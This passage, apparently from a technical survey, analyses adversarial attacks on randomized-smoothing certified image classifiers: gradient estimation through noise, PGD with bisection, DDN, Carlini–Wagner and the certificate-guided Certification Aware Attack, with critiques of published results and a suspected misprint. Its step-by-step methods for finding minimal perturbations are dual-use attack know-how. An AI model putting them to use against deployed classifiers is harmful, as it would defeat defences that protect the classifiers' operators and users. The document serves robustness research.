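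The main binary test distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, with 13,007 training images and 2,163 test images. At q = 0.3, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified against 1,000 flips on 57 per cent of the test images. Attacks that Rosenfeld and colleagues devised for an undefended network, and describe as rudimentary, reduced its accuracy to 15 per cent. When they attacked the smoothed classifier, its accuracy stayed within 10 percentage points of the certified accuracy, and the gap shrank as q decreased. They think the gap may come from looseness in the Chernoff bound, and expect the true robustness to be closer to the accuracy measured under attack.

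These curves are close in accuracy at a given number of flips, which is a weaker result than closeness in distance. At q = 0.45, certified accuracy falls from 70.0 per cent at 500 flips to 65.6 per cent at 1,000. If the attack needed twice the certified number of flips on every image, its curve would still be within five points of the certified one at 1,000 flips. A factor of two is plausible because Rosenfeld and colleagues also describe a tighter combinatorial certificate that covers about twice as many flips for the same bound on the vote probability. The close match in accuracy therefore does not rule out a gap ratio of about 2.

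### From two labels to many

With more labels, the attack splits into one binary problem for each rival. Let A be the label that g returns at x, and let t be another label with vote probability p_t. The margin between the two is

h_t = (σ/2)( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_t) ).

h_t is zero where A and t are equally probable, and where it is positive it equals the certified radius against t. Each of the two terms σΦ⁻¹(p) has a gradient of length at most 1, and h_t is half their difference, so ‖∇h_t‖ ≤ 1 as before. The penalty method and the Newton step still apply with h_t in place of h.

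The attacker solves the problem for every t and keeps the shortest perturbation. If every subproblem were solved exactly, the result would be r*, because the label can change only where some other label becomes at least as probable as A. The new label need not be t, since a third label may already be more probable than both at the point where t and A are equal. That is enough for an untargeted attack, which only has to change g's label. A targeted attack has to make t more probable than every other label, which adds a constraint for each of them.

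Once an attack aimed at one label has succeeded, the attacker can also use the pairwise radii to skip every rival label whose certified radius is larger than the distance found.

The shortcut in CERTIFY treats all the rival labels as one, which is safe only for certificates. An attack that does the same stops as soon as p_A falls to one half, when A may still lead, for instance with half the votes against ten rivals on 5 per cent each. In that case the perturbation has not changed the label, so its length does not give an upper bound on r*.

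Cohen and colleagues had a related difficulty attacking their own classifiers. They maximised the base classifier's average loss on noisy copies of the perturbed image, but acknowledged that the true objective is to find a perturbation that makes some particular rival class overtake the original label. The average loss can rise without that happening, for example if the base classifier becomes confidently wrong on a minority of the noisy copies.

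## Searching with gradients through the noise

The Newton step and the penalty method both use the gradient of the margin h. A neural network offers no formula for it, so an attacker has to estimate it from noisy copies of the input. The natural tool is backpropagation, the standard algorithm for differentiating a network's output. But when an attacker applies it to the sampled vote share

p̂(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ f(x + εᵢ),

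where ε₁ to εₘ are m draws of the noise, the result is zero. Each vote is 0 or 1, and a very small movement of x changes none of them unless a noisy copy lies exactly on a boundary of f. The vote probability p is still differentiable, but a finite sample almost never contains a copy close enough to a boundary to reveal its slope.

### Gradients from votes alone

One remedy takes the earlier formula ∇p = E[f(x + ε) ε]/σ² and replaces the expectation with an average over the sample:

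(1/(mσ²)) Σᵢ f(x + εᵢ) εᵢ.

Statisticians call this a score-function estimate. It is correct on average, but its sampling noise grows with the number of input coordinates d.

Suppose p = 0.5, and subtract 1/2 from every vote. This leaves the expected value unchanged, because the noise averages to zero, but it reduces the error. Each term in the average is now ε/(2σ²) with a plus or minus sign, and its squared length is about d/(4σ²). Averaging m independent terms leaves an error with squared length of about d/(4mσ²). The true gradient is at most φ(0)/σ long, so its squared length is at most 1/(2πσ²). The error therefore exceeds the largest possible signal until

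m = πd/2 ≈ 1.6d.

For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, that is about 4,800 noisy copies per gradient, and for 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet images it is about 236,000. Using raw votes of 0 and 1 doubles both numbers.

The gradient is harder to estimate at the start of an attack, when almost all the votes agree. At p = 0.99 its length is at most 0.027/σ, and the break-even point rises to 14d, or about 43,000 copies on CIFAR-10, if the attacker subtracts the mean vote, and to 4.3 million otherwise. The table shows the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients, assuming the true gradient has its maximum length and the attacker subtracts the mean vote.

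| Noisy copies | CIFAR-10, p = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, p = 0.99 | ImageNet, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.55 |

Salman and colleagues tried this estimate on CIFAR-10 and found the attack quite weak. They suspected its variance was too high, and the arithmetic supports this. Because they did not subtract a mean, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient could not exceed about 0.006 with 128 copies and an average score of 0.99, whereas two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.018.

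### Replacing votes with scores

Before a network chooses a label, it computes a number for each one, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive scores that sum to 1, and the label with the highest score gets the vote. Write F(z) for the softmax score of the original label at a point z. Unlike the vote, F changes smoothly with z, so backpropagation works on it. Salman and colleagues therefore attack the average score

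G(x) = E[F(x + ε)]

instead of g, and estimate its gradient by averaging ∇F over m noisy copies.

The half-space shows why gradients need far fewer samples than votes. If F depends only on the distance to a flat boundary, ∇F is perpendicular to that boundary at every noisy copy, so one copy gives the exact direction. Finding the same direction from votes takes thousands of copies, because each vote provides only one bit instead of the whole vector that a backward pass provides. Gradients in real networks vary more from copy to copy, but Salman and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement beyond 128 copies on CIFAR-10, about a fortieth of the break-even number for votes.

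The drawback is that G and the vote probability can disagree. Suppose the original label scores 0.51 on 60 per cent of the noisy copies and 0.01 on the rest. With two labels, it wins the vote, but its average score is only 0.31. An attack that stopped when G fell below one half would report a flip that had not happened. Salman and colleagues found empirically that perturbations aimed at G also work well against g, but the attacker still has to count votes at the end.

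Multiplying the logits by a constant β before the softmax brings the scores closer to votes, but as β grows, fewer copies contribute to the gradient. With two labels, F lies between 0.01 and 0.99 only where the logits differ by less than 4.6/β, so raising β tenfold cuts the share of useful copies to roughly a tenth. Salman and colleagues used β = 1 and left open whether another value would strengthen the attack.

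The Gumbel-softmax, which Jang and colleagues introduced in 2017, is another smooth substitute. It adds an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit, divides the sums by a temperature and applies the softmax. At a low temperature nearly all the weight falls on one label, so the output resembles a vote, but backpropagation still works. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) uses it in place of the network's final choice of label, to change the classifier as little as possible and give the attacker the hardest case. According to the paper, the attacks also work with ordinary softmax outputs.

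The Gumbel-softmax seems to offer little for finding the smallest perturbation. In its standard form, the label with the largest logit plus Gumbel noise is a random draw whose probabilities are the softmax scores, so at low temperature the average output is again F rather than the hard vote. The extra randomness makes the gradient noisier without bringing the attack's target closer to g.

### Two losses that look alike

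Salman and colleagues maximise

−log( (1/m) Σᵢ F(x + δ + εᵢ) ),

the negative logarithm of the average score. Cohen and colleagues had earlier maximised

(1/m) Σᵢ −log F(x + δ + εᵢ),

the average of the negative logarithms. Averaging the loss over random changes to the input is a general recipe for attacking randomised systems, known as expectation over transformation. Here the order of the two operations matters.

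If there are only two labels and the original one scores 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.01 on another, only the first copy still votes for it. The loss of Salman and colleagues is the negative logarithm of the average score, 0.455. It equals 0.79 and is equally sensitive to both scores. The averaged loss is the mean of the two negative logarithms. It equals 2.36 and is 90 times as sensitive to the score of 0.01 as to the score of 0.9. The softmax offsets part of this imbalance, because scores near 0 or 1 respond only weakly to the logits. In terms of sensitivity to the logits, the loss of Salman and colleagues gives the first copy nine times the weight of the second, while the averaged loss gives the second copy ten times the weight of the first.

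An attack that maximises the averaged loss can therefore increase it while moving away from a flip. If the two scores change from 0.9 and 0.01 to 0.99 and 0.0001, the averaged loss nearly doubles, to 4.61, yet the average score of the original label rises to 0.495. This hardly matters early in an attack, because both losses weight the copies in almost the same proportions while every score is close to 1. The difference grows as the original label loses votes. It has lost about half of them near the decision boundary of g, where a minimum-distortion attack does most of its searching.

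Salman and colleagues call the distinction crucial in practice. They cite as evidence that Cohen and colleagues' attack was not effective, but the two attacks also differed in data set, network and number of noise samples. With a single noisy copy, the two losses are identical, and the attack of Salman and colleagues did worse than an ordinary gradient attack on the base classifier without noise.

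They also point out that the logarithm biases their gradient estimate for any finite m. The bias does no harm if the attacker normalises each step to a fixed length. The gradient of the logarithm is the averaged gradient of F divided by the average score, and normalising cancels that division because the average score is positive.

### The procedure

Running projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly with different budgets turns it into a minimum-distortion attack:

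1. Choose a budget r and start from δ = 0 or from a small random displacement.
2. Draw m noise vectors and estimate the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Divide the gradient by its length and move δ by a fixed step in that direction.
4. If δ is longer than r, shrink it to length r. Then clip x + δ to valid pixel values.
5. After T rounds of steps 2 to 4, test the label of x + δ on fresh noisy copies.
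6. If the label has changed, reduce the budget, and otherwise increase it, halving the interval between the largest failure and the smallest success each time.

The clipping in step 4 cannot lengthen δ, because every pixel of x is already in the valid range. Step 4 clips x + δ but not the noisy copies, because g is defined with unclipped Gaussian noise and the certificate covers only that classifier.

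The bisection can start from R, below which no perturbation can succeed. If the attack succeeds at 4R, six halvings narrow the interval to 0.05R. With 20 steps per run and 128 noisy copies per step, the six runs take 15,360 forward and backward passes. With 1,000 copies they take 120,000, which is comparable to the 100,000 forward passes of CERTIFY. Bisection also means the attacker doesn't have to guess a budget. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* uses a heuristic to choose the budget, because one that is too large makes the attack trivial and one that is too small makes it impossible.

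A perfect attack that succeeded at one budget would succeed at every larger one. Real attacks sometimes fail at a budget where a solution exists. The bisection then moves to larger budgets and never returns to the smaller ones. The attacker should keep the shortest perturbation found in any run and repeat failed runs from other starting points.

With more than two labels, the attacker repeats the search for each rival label. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) pushes a batch of noisy copies towards one wrong label at a time and keeps the best result. The attack aims for a wrong label with a large certified radius and penalises visible changes in colour and texture instead of Euclidean length, so the lengths of its perturbations are poor estimates of r*. On ImageNet, searching for every rival takes 999 runs per image, unless the pairwise radii or the vote counts eliminate most of them.

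### Three ways to minimise the length

PGD with bisection is the easiest to interpret. Each run has an explicit budget, so the result can be compared directly with a multiple of R, and gradient noise affects the search path but not the budget. However, the method wastes computation because the search normally restarts for each new budget and most runs end far from r*.

The Carlini–Wagner attack penalises the remaining margin, so it can move along the boundary towards the nearest point. With noise, the attacker sometimes applies the penalty after the label has changed and sometimes drops it too early. In the half-space example with σ = 0.5 and R = 1.163, suppose the attacker knows the gradient but estimates the margin from 128 fresh votes at each step. A penalty constant of c = 2.4 would reach the boundary if the margin were known exactly, but with these estimates it settles about 0.07 short,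 while c = 10 settles about 0.04 beyond. The search for c then has to rely on noisy estimates of whether the label has changed, and each value of c requires a full optimisation.

After each gradient step, the decoupled direction and norm (DDN) attack of Rony and colleagues rescales δ to a target length. It reduces that length by a small percentage if the current point is adversarial and increases it by the same percentage if not. The target length ends up oscillating around the distance to the boundary, so one run replaces the whole bisection. DDN also has no penalty constant to tune. Salman and colleagues adapted it to smoothed classifiers by substituting their own gradient estimate.

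They used DDN to generate training examples and ran it for only 2 to 10 steps, far fewer than in the original work and too few to measure a smallest perturbation. Their target length starts at 1 and changes by 5 per cent per step, so after ten steps it lies between 0.60 and 1.63. An image with r* = 0.3 needs at least 24 steps. DDN also relies on checking correctly at every step whether the label has changed. On the same half-space, a point 5 per cent short of the boundary appears to have changed label in about one in seven checks with 128 votes. An attacker who keeps the shortest apparent success will tend to select these errors.

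PGD with bisection is probably the safest choice for a first measurement, because a wrong verdict affects one budget and is easy to recheck. DDN is a good option when there are many images and enough votes for each verdict. The Carlini–Wagner penalty makes most sense for the final refinement of a flip that another attack has found.

### Signs of a weak search

An attack that estimates the gradient from too few noisy copies finds a longer perturbation than necessary, even when it succeeds. Part of each step goes in a random direction, which adds length without reducing the margin. On a half-space, where r* = R, a perturbation whose cosine with the correct direction is 0.41 must be 1/0.41 ≈ 2.4 times as long as R to reach the boundary. Gradient noise alone can therefore produce a measured gap ratio of 2.4 when the true value of r*/R is 1.

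Drawing fresh noise at every step reduces the problem, because the random errors in the gradients partly cancel. Twenty steps with a cosine of 0.41 each add up to a perturbation with a cosine of 0.90, and the gap ratio on the half-space falls to 1.11. If the attacker uses the same noise vectors at every step, the errors point the same way each time and the ratio stays near 2.4. However, reusing noise makes the loss a fixed function, so the attacker can tell whether a step has reduced it. Salman and colleagues reused noise during training and believed that it stabilised the attack. The attack can also overfit to the reused noise, so that the label changes under those vectors but not under new ones.

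A poor start has other visible effects. At p = 0.99, all 128 votes agree in 28 per cent of samples. The score-function estimate is then exactly zero if the attacker subtracts the mean vote, and otherwise it is just an average of the noise. Softmax scores still give a direction in these cases, but a few noisy copies near the boundary determine it. Different random starts may then reach different parts of the boundary, so that attack distances for the same image vary widely.

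One can test for all of these problems by doubling the number of copies, steps and starts, one at a time. If the attack distance falls, part of the earlier gap came from the search. If it stays the same, that is weaker evidence that the search did not contribute, because every run may share a defect such as a misleading loss.

### The attack experiments of 2019

Cohen and colleagues attacked their smoothed ImageNet classifier, a 50-layer residual network with σ = 0.25, using PGD on the averaged loss. Each run took 20 normalised steps of length 0.1, with 1,000 fresh noisy copies per step. They attacked only images that the classifier labelled correctly and for which CERTIFY, at α = 0.01, returned a radius R. They found an adversarial perturbation within 1.5R for 17 per cent of the images and within 2R for 53 per cent.

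The gap ratio was at most 2 for about half of the images. The experiment gives no upper bound for the other 47 per cent, and there is reason to think that a better attack would have succeeded more often. The loss was not the true objective, and Cohen and colleagues considered effective attacks on smoothed classifiers outside the scope of their paper. Short steps also limited the attack. R can reach 0.98 at these settings, so the larger budget can be 1.96, while 20 steps of 0.1 cover at most 2.0. The attack could therefore reach the edge of the permitted region for the most secure images only by following an almost straight path. The certificate also contributed to the ratio, because CERTIFY used its one-sided shortcut on a problem with 1,000 labels.

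Later in 2019, Salman and colleagues attacked Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers, which were 110-layer residual networks. They ran 20 steps of PGD on the logarithm of the average score over between 1 and 128 noisy copies. For both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, they took the best result at each radius among classifiers with σ = 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Using more copies made the attack stronger, so the accuracy under attack fell closer to the certified accuracy.

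They published the accuracy under attack only as curves, but a remark in the paper puts limits on it. They also trained new classifiers on perturbations from their attack, and report that the certified accuracy of these classifiers is higher than the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers under attack. The accuracy under attack must therefore lie between two published certified accuracies:

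| Radius | Lower limit: certified accuracy of the attacked classifiers | Upper limit: certified accuracy of the new classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 29% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% |

Comparing the radii at which the two curves reach the same accuracy converts these limits into distances. At radius 1.0, fewer than 38 per cent of images survive the attack. By interpolation, the certified accuracy of the same classifiers falls to 38 per cent at a radius of about 0.61. At that accuracy, the attack radius is therefore at most 1.6 times the certified radius. The other rows give factors between 1.7 and 1.8. These factors compare percentiles of the whole test set, with the best σ at each radius, so individual images may have much larger or smaller gap ratios. The factors are still lower than the ratio near 2 for the median ImageNet image, as one would expect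 with a better loss and ten labels instead of 1,000.

Abstentions affect this comparison because Salman and colleagues count an image as correct under attack only if the prediction procedure returns the right label. An attack therefore succeeds if it makes the vote close enough that the procedure abstains. With 100,000 votes this makes almost no difference, since the procedure abstains only when the leading label has less than about 50.5 per cent of the votes. With 100 votes it abstains up to about 66 per cent, so the attacker need only reduce the margin h to 0.43σ instead of zero. Salman and colleagues did observe higher accuracy under attack when the classifier used more votes.

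How the base classifier is trained also affects the result. In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) used the attack of Salman and colleagues to separate the effect of smoothing from that of training on noisy images. Training with noise gave some robustness even without smoothing, while smoothing was not effective for networks trained without noise. When a small perturbation flips such a network, this mostly reflects the network's poor performance on noisy images.

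### Classifiers with a denoiser

Both experiments used networks trained on noisy images. A newer design places a denoiser in front of an existing classifier, which is left unchanged. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this denoised smoothing and notes that the denoiser is typically a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. The base classifier f is then the denoiser and the classifier together, and the certificate applies without modification.

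The gradient methods also work here if the attacker differentiates through both the denoiser and the classifier. Leaving out the denoiser would give gradients for a different classifier, at noisy inputs it was never trained to handle. If the denoiser runs once per noisy copy, the attack needs one extra forward and backward pass for each copy. If it runs many times in sequence, backpropagation must store or recompute every stage, and memory use grows with the number of stages. The score-function estimate avoids this memory use but still needs about 236,000 copies per gradient to break even on a full-sized ImageNet image. The gap ratios from 2019 may not hold for these classifiers, because r*/R depends on the shape of the decision regions, which a denoiser changes.

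## Using the certificate to guide the attack

PGD, DDN and the Carlini–Wagner penalty take a direction from the gradient, but the attacker has to set the distance by choosing a step size, a budget or a penalty constant. The certified radius can supply that distance. Before the label has changed, the attacker must move at least that far to change it. Once it has changed, the attacker can move back by the certified radius at the new point without losing the change. The Certification Aware Attack uses the radius in both ways. *Et Tu Certifications*, by Andrew Cullen and four colleagues, presented the attack at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. *The Certification Paradox* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2023) had described an earlier version with different results.

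### Stage one: leaving the certified balls

At each point it visits, the attack runs the network on noisy copies and estimates E₀ and E₁, the vote probabilities of the leading label and the runner-up. From confidence bounds on these it computes a certified radius r, just as a defender would. While the label is unchanged, the attack moves in the direction that reduces E₀ − E₁ fastest. Every point closer than r has the same label, so a shorter step cannot succeed. The attack therefore moves slightly farther than r, by a distance of (1 + δ)r in total, where δ is a small constant such as 0.05.

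The attack also stores the certified balls around all earlier points. It searches along the gradient direction for the nearest point outside all of them, and multiplies the distance to that point by 1 + δ. The settings ε_min and ε_max limit the step length. If ε_max is smaller than the certified radius r, the step stays inside the ball and cannot flip the label, but the attack can correct its direction more often.

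With two labels, E₀ − E₁ equals 2p − 1, so its gradient points the same way as the gradient of the signed margin h. A Newton step from x has length R/‖∇h‖, while the stage-one step has length R, ignoring the factor 1 + δ. The stage-one step is therefore a conservative Newton step that assumes the steepest slope the theorem allows.

For the slab |z| < 1 with σ = 0.5, the first Newton step from z = 0.05 overshot to 3.83. The stage-one step from the same point, with δ = 0.05, is 0.881 long and ends at 0.931, still inside the slab. The next step ends at 1.003, just past the boundary.

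### Stage two: moving back without losing the flip

Suppose the attack has reached a point y where the smoothed classifier returns a wrong label with certified radius r. Every point within r of y also receives that wrong label. The attack can therefore move a distance of (1 − δ)r straight back towards the original input x, which shortens the perturbation but keeps it adversarial. It then computes a new radius and repeats the step. As in stage one, the attack can use the balls of all earlier flipped points, and ε_max limits the distance it moves.

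*Et Tu Certifications* counts a flip as successful only if the certified radius at the new point is above zero. The stated reason is that an input on the decision boundary would have a radius of zero, and an operator who monitors certificates would probably inspect it. The rule also helps with measurement, because a positive radius means the sampled votes establish the new label with the chosen confidence. If the label has changed but the radius is still zero, the attack takes a step of length ε_min that increases the new label's lead.

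Stage two moves only along the straight line between y and x, so it finds where that line crosses the decision boundary, which may not be the boundary point nearest x. On a half-space, if the line from x to y is 30 degrees off the shortest route to the boundary, the final perturbation stays about 15 per cent too long however many times stage two repeats. The Carlini–Wagner attack and DDN can correct this error by moving along the boundary.

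When there are more than two labels, the attack also keeps the first wrong label it finds, even though another may be nearer. Cullen and his co-authors acknowledge this limit. It ought to matter most on ImageNet, where each image has 999 wrong labels.

### Both stages on a half-space

In the running example, f is a half-space, σ = 0.5 and the original label has a vote probability of 0.99, so R and r* are both 1.1632. With δ = 0.05, exact vote probabilities and no limits on the step length, the attack proceeds as follows:

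| Point | Distance from x | Label | Vote probability of that label | Certified radius | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | original | 0.990 | 1.1632 | 1.2213 outwards |
| After stage one | 1.2213 | new | 0.546 | 0.0582 | 0.0553 back |
| After one retreat | 1.1661 | new | 0.502 | 0.0029 | 0.0028 back |
| After two retreats | 1.1633 | new | 0.5001 | 0.0001 | |

One step flips the label. Each retreat then removes 95 per cent of the gap ratio's remaining excess over 1, so the ratio falls from 1.05 to 1.0025 and then to 1.0001.

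The published formula for stage two would not produce the last two rows. Leaving out the projection onto valid pixel values, it reads

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − s (x₀ − xᵢ)/‖x₀ − xᵢ‖,

where x₀ is the original input, xᵢ the current point and s a positive step length. The vector x₀ − xᵢ points back to the original input, so subtracting it moves the attack further away. In the example, the distance would grow from 1.2213 to 1.2766 and then to 1.3843. The label would stay flipped, but the perturbation would get longer with every step.

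The algorithm in the published appendix does not resolve this, because the relevant line only refers back to the same formula. One form of the algorithm in the 2023 version does resolve it. Cullen and colleagues subtract the gradient of ‖x′ − x‖ there, where x′ is the current point. That gradient points away from x, so subtracting it moves the attack back towards x. The surrounding text also describes a stage that shortens the perturbation. The minus sign in the formula is therefore almost certainly a misprint, and anyone implementing the attack from the formula should use a plus instead.

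### The same example with sampled votes

In the 2023 version, Cullen and colleagues estimated the vote probabilities from 1,500 noisy copies on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and from 600 on ImageNet, with α = 0.005. Suppose 1,485 of 1,500 copies in the half-space example receive the original label. The Clopper–Pearson bound then gives a certified radius of 1.041 instead of 1.163. A step of 1.05 times that radius stops 0.070 short of the boundary, so stage one needs more steps. The attack itself uses Goodman's 1965 simultaneous confidence intervals, which cover several labels at once, rather than the Clopper–Pearson bound.

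Within about 0.042 of the boundary, on either side, 1,500 votes are typically too few to establish which label has the majority. The certified radius is then zero, and the attack has to advance by ε_min. A flip that meets the confidence rule therefore typically lies at least 0.042 beyond the boundary, or 1.205 from x. A perturbation of length 1.205 is 16 per cent longer than the sampled radius of 1.041, even though the exact certified radius for this classifier equals r*.

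The effect is much larger for less secure inputs. If the original label has a vote probability of 0.6, the same calculation gives an excess of about 100 per cent. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, Cullen and colleagues observed that the excess over the certified radius grows as the leading label's vote share falls, and suggested that certificates for such inputs might be improved. Sampling alone would produce a similar pattern, so this is weak evidence that the theorem is loose for those inputs.

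### Results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The main experiments compared the certificate-guided attack with PGD, Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and AutoAttack on smoothed versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the decision boundary as flat, and AutoAttack runs a set of attacks meant to work without tuning. *Et Tu Certifications* also includes a smaller test on MNIST with certificates from interval bound propagation, which tracks ranges of values through the network instead of sampling votes.

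The main measure is the median percentage by which the attack distance exceeds the certified radius, so 56 per cent corresponds to a gap ratio of 1.56. For the Certification Aware Attack (CAA), the 2024 paper reports 56 per cent on CIFAR-10 at both noise levels, 82 and 90 per cent on MNIST, and 127 and 157 per cent on ImageNet. The table compares these figures with those from the 2023 version, which also include results for PGD.

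| Data set | σ | CAA excess, 2024 | CAA excess, 2023 | PGD excess, 2023 | CAA success rate, 2023 | PGD success rate, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 82% | 56% | 54% | 65% | 51% |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 90% | 58% | 68% | 100% | 68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 56% | 56% | 65% | 91% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 56% | 67% | 90% | 100% | 94% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 127% | 123% | 141% | 54% | 59% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 157% | 227% | 254% | 40% | 46% |

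In 2023, the Certification Aware Attack's median perturbation on CIFAR-10 had length 0.91 at σ = 0.5, compared with 0.96 for PGD, and 1.32 at σ = 1.0, compared with 1.45. On ImageNet, its medians were 1.03 at σ = 0.5 and 1.10 at σ = 1.0, compared with 1.25 and 1.68 for PGD. The attack took 3.1 seconds per ImageNet image at σ = 0.5, while PGD took 31. It needs a lot of memory, around 10 GB for a CIFAR-10 image with 1,500 noisy copies, because the implementation processes all the copies at once.

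The two versions differ by up to 70 percentage points, although they nominally use the same attack on the same type of network. Part of the reason may be how the settings were chosen. The 2024 paper uses the settings with the smallest excess among those with a success rate above 90 per cent, or the settings with the highest success rate if none reached 90 per cent. On MNIST at σ = 0.5, where the 2023 attack succeeded on only 65 per cent of inputs, a higher success rate would bring in harder inputs and raise the median. This does not explain the rise at σ = 1.0, where the attack already succeeded every time.

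### Testing the comparison with PGD

All these sizes are medians over successful attacks, so each attack is measured on a different set of inputs, and comparing the medians can be misleading. In the 2023 results for MNIST at σ = 1.0, the Certification Aware Attack had a larger median perturbation than PGD (2.46 against 2.19), yet it found the smallest perturbation of all the attacks in 97 per cent of cases. PGD's median excludes the 32 per cent of inputs on which it failed, which were probably the harder ones.

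On ImageNet the same effect favours the Certification Aware Attack. In the 2024 results at σ = 0.5, it succeeded on 63 per cent of inputs and PGD on 82 per cent. Its median excess of 127 per cent is calculated over successes only, so it flipped about 32 per cent of all the inputs attacked with an excess of 127 per cent or less. Counting failures as infinitely long would make the two medians comparable. The new median would be the 79th percentile of the Certification Aware Attack's successes and the 61st percentile of PGD's, but we cannot tell from the published medians which of these is smaller. Because neither attack reached 90 per cent success, the selection rule also chose PGD's settings for their success rate. Larger steps generally raise that rate but also lengthen the perturbations.

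Comparing the attacks at equal success rates removes part of this problem. *Et Tu Certifications* plots excess against success rate over a wide range of settings and reports that the new attack's perturbations are smaller than those of PGD and Carlini–Wagner throughout. The difference is 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 and over 30 on MNIST and ImageNet. This is better evidence for the attack than the medians, though attacks with the same success rate may still succeed on different images.

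Cullen and colleagues tuned the attacks unevenly, searching 60 combinations of settings for their own, 10 step sizes for PGD and 7 penalty constants for Carlini–Wagner. On ImageNet, they could use only 50 images to tune PGD and Carlini–Wagner, compared with 500 elsewhere. In the 2023 results, Carlini–Wagner perturbations had a median size of 33.56 on ImageNet at σ = 0.5. An attack that explicitly penalises length should not normally return perturbations more than thirty times as long as those from a competing attack, so this baseline was probably badly configured.

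In the 2023 experiments, PGD took 100 steps of fixed length 0.078 and did not shorten the perturbation at the end. Cullen and colleagues attribute their advantage mainly to adjusting the step size near the boundary, where a fixed step keeps overshooting. An attacker could get much of the same benefit without a certificate by bisecting the line between x and PGD's flipped point, testing the label each time. Five tests would narrow an uncertainty of 0.078 to about 0.0025 if the votes were reliable. The comparison did not include PGD with this bisection, so the experiments do not show how much of the improvement comes from the certificate.

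The ImageNet figures also do not beat the attack that Cohen and colleagues ran in 2019, which succeeded within twice the certified radius on 53 per cent of images. However, the settings differed, and the ratio is larger partly because the certificates are smaller. With only 600 votes and α = 0.005, the certified radius cannot exceed about 2.37σ.

The gap ratio depends heavily on its denominator, the certified radius, and a further test on CIFAR-10 gives an extreme example. Cullen and colleagues trained a 110-layer network with MACER, a method that tries to enlarge the certified radius during training. At σ = 1.0, the new attack's median perturbation had length 1.38, close to that for the ordinary network, but the excess over the certified radius was 12,654 per cent, a gap ratio of about 128. They explain that the certified radii were an order of magnitude smaller than in the main experiments.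 Despite its aim, MACER had apparently produced a network with hardly any certified robustness, and the ratio mostly reflects this. The new attack succeeded on 59 per cent of inputs, compared with 98 per cent for PGD.

Several headline figures in the 2024 paper do not match its results table. For ImageNet at σ = 1.0, the text says that the new attack found the smallest perturbation 54 per cent of the time, but the table gives 63 per cent. The text also says that the attack's ImageNet perturbations were 52 per cent smaller on average and, elsewhere, up to 55 per cent smaller, but the medians in the table give 44 and 58 per cent. The reported 24 per cent reduction in attack size, after allowing for the certified radius, is a reduction only in the excess over that radius. If the new attack's excess is 56 per cent, a rival's would be 74 per cent, and the new attack's perturbations would be only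 about 10 per cent smaller.

*Et Tu Certifications* claims in its abstract that the attack finds norm-minimising examples "74% more often than comparable attacks". In the 2023 table, the share of cases in which the attack found the smallest perturbation averages exactly 74 per cent over the six experiments. The claim may therefore have originally been "in 74 per cent of cases", which means something different.

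### Whether publishing certificates helps attackers

*Et Tu Certifications* concludes that certificates can make the models they describe less secure. An attacker who uses a certificate can find smaller perturbations, which are harder to detect, so the attacker could mislead a system more often before anyone notices. Cullen and his co-authors think the only appropriate defence is to keep both the certificates and the vote probabilities used to compute them confidential.

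The main objection is that the attacker does not need a published certificate. Under the threat model, the attacker has gradients, predictions and the noise level σ, and can therefore sample the votes and compute σΦ⁻¹(q) directly. The attack also needs certificates at every intermediate point of the search, which no defender would have published. Publishing the radius of the original image would save the attacker only one of these many calculations. The experiments compare different attacks, so they do not measure the effect of publication. That would require running the same attack with and without access to the defender's certificates.

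Hiding σ would not help much either. In an appendix, Cullen and colleagues show that an attacker who overestimates σ by 50 per cent can still find smaller perturbations in some settings. Unlike the defender, the attacker does not need a valid certificate, because an incorrect radius only leads to a poor step, which the next batch of votes reveals.

The argument for confidentiality is stronger when the attacker cannot run the model and can only send inputs to a remote service. If the service returns a certified radius with each label, an attacker who knows σ can recover the lower bound on the vote probability from q = Φ(R/σ). The attacker can also compare the radii of nearby inputs to estimate the slope of h, which a label alone does not reveal. The service also does the sampling for the attacker. Research papers usually publish a table of certified accuracy over a test set, which does not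 give the radius for any particular input. Confidentiality therefore makes sense for individual radii from a closed service, but does little to protect a model that attackers can download.

The claim appears in the literature on AI standards without these distinctions. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI systems, lists the exploitation of robustness certificates as a risk source and describes attacks that succeed just outside the certified region. "Just outside" overstates the result, because the measured perturbations were typically 56 to 157 per cent longer than the certified radius.

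### The 2025 position paper

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the argument from one attack to certified robustness in general. They still hold that certificates give attackers an information advantage, and recommend limiting access to trusted users. Their broader objection concerns what users believe a certificate guarantees. They call one problem the "paradox of detection without distinction" and prove that adversarial inputs can have certificates too. In the half-space example, for instance, the smoothed classifier returns the wrong label at 1.2213 from x, with a certified radius of 0.058. A certificate shows that the label is constant around an input, not that the label is correct or the input is unaltered. The attack in *Breaking certified defenses* had already exploited this in 2020 by searching for wrong labels with large certified radii.

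Cullen and colleagues add that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that talk of guaranteed robustness leads people to expect more than the methods can deliver. They warn of security theatre, measures that reassure people without protecting them.

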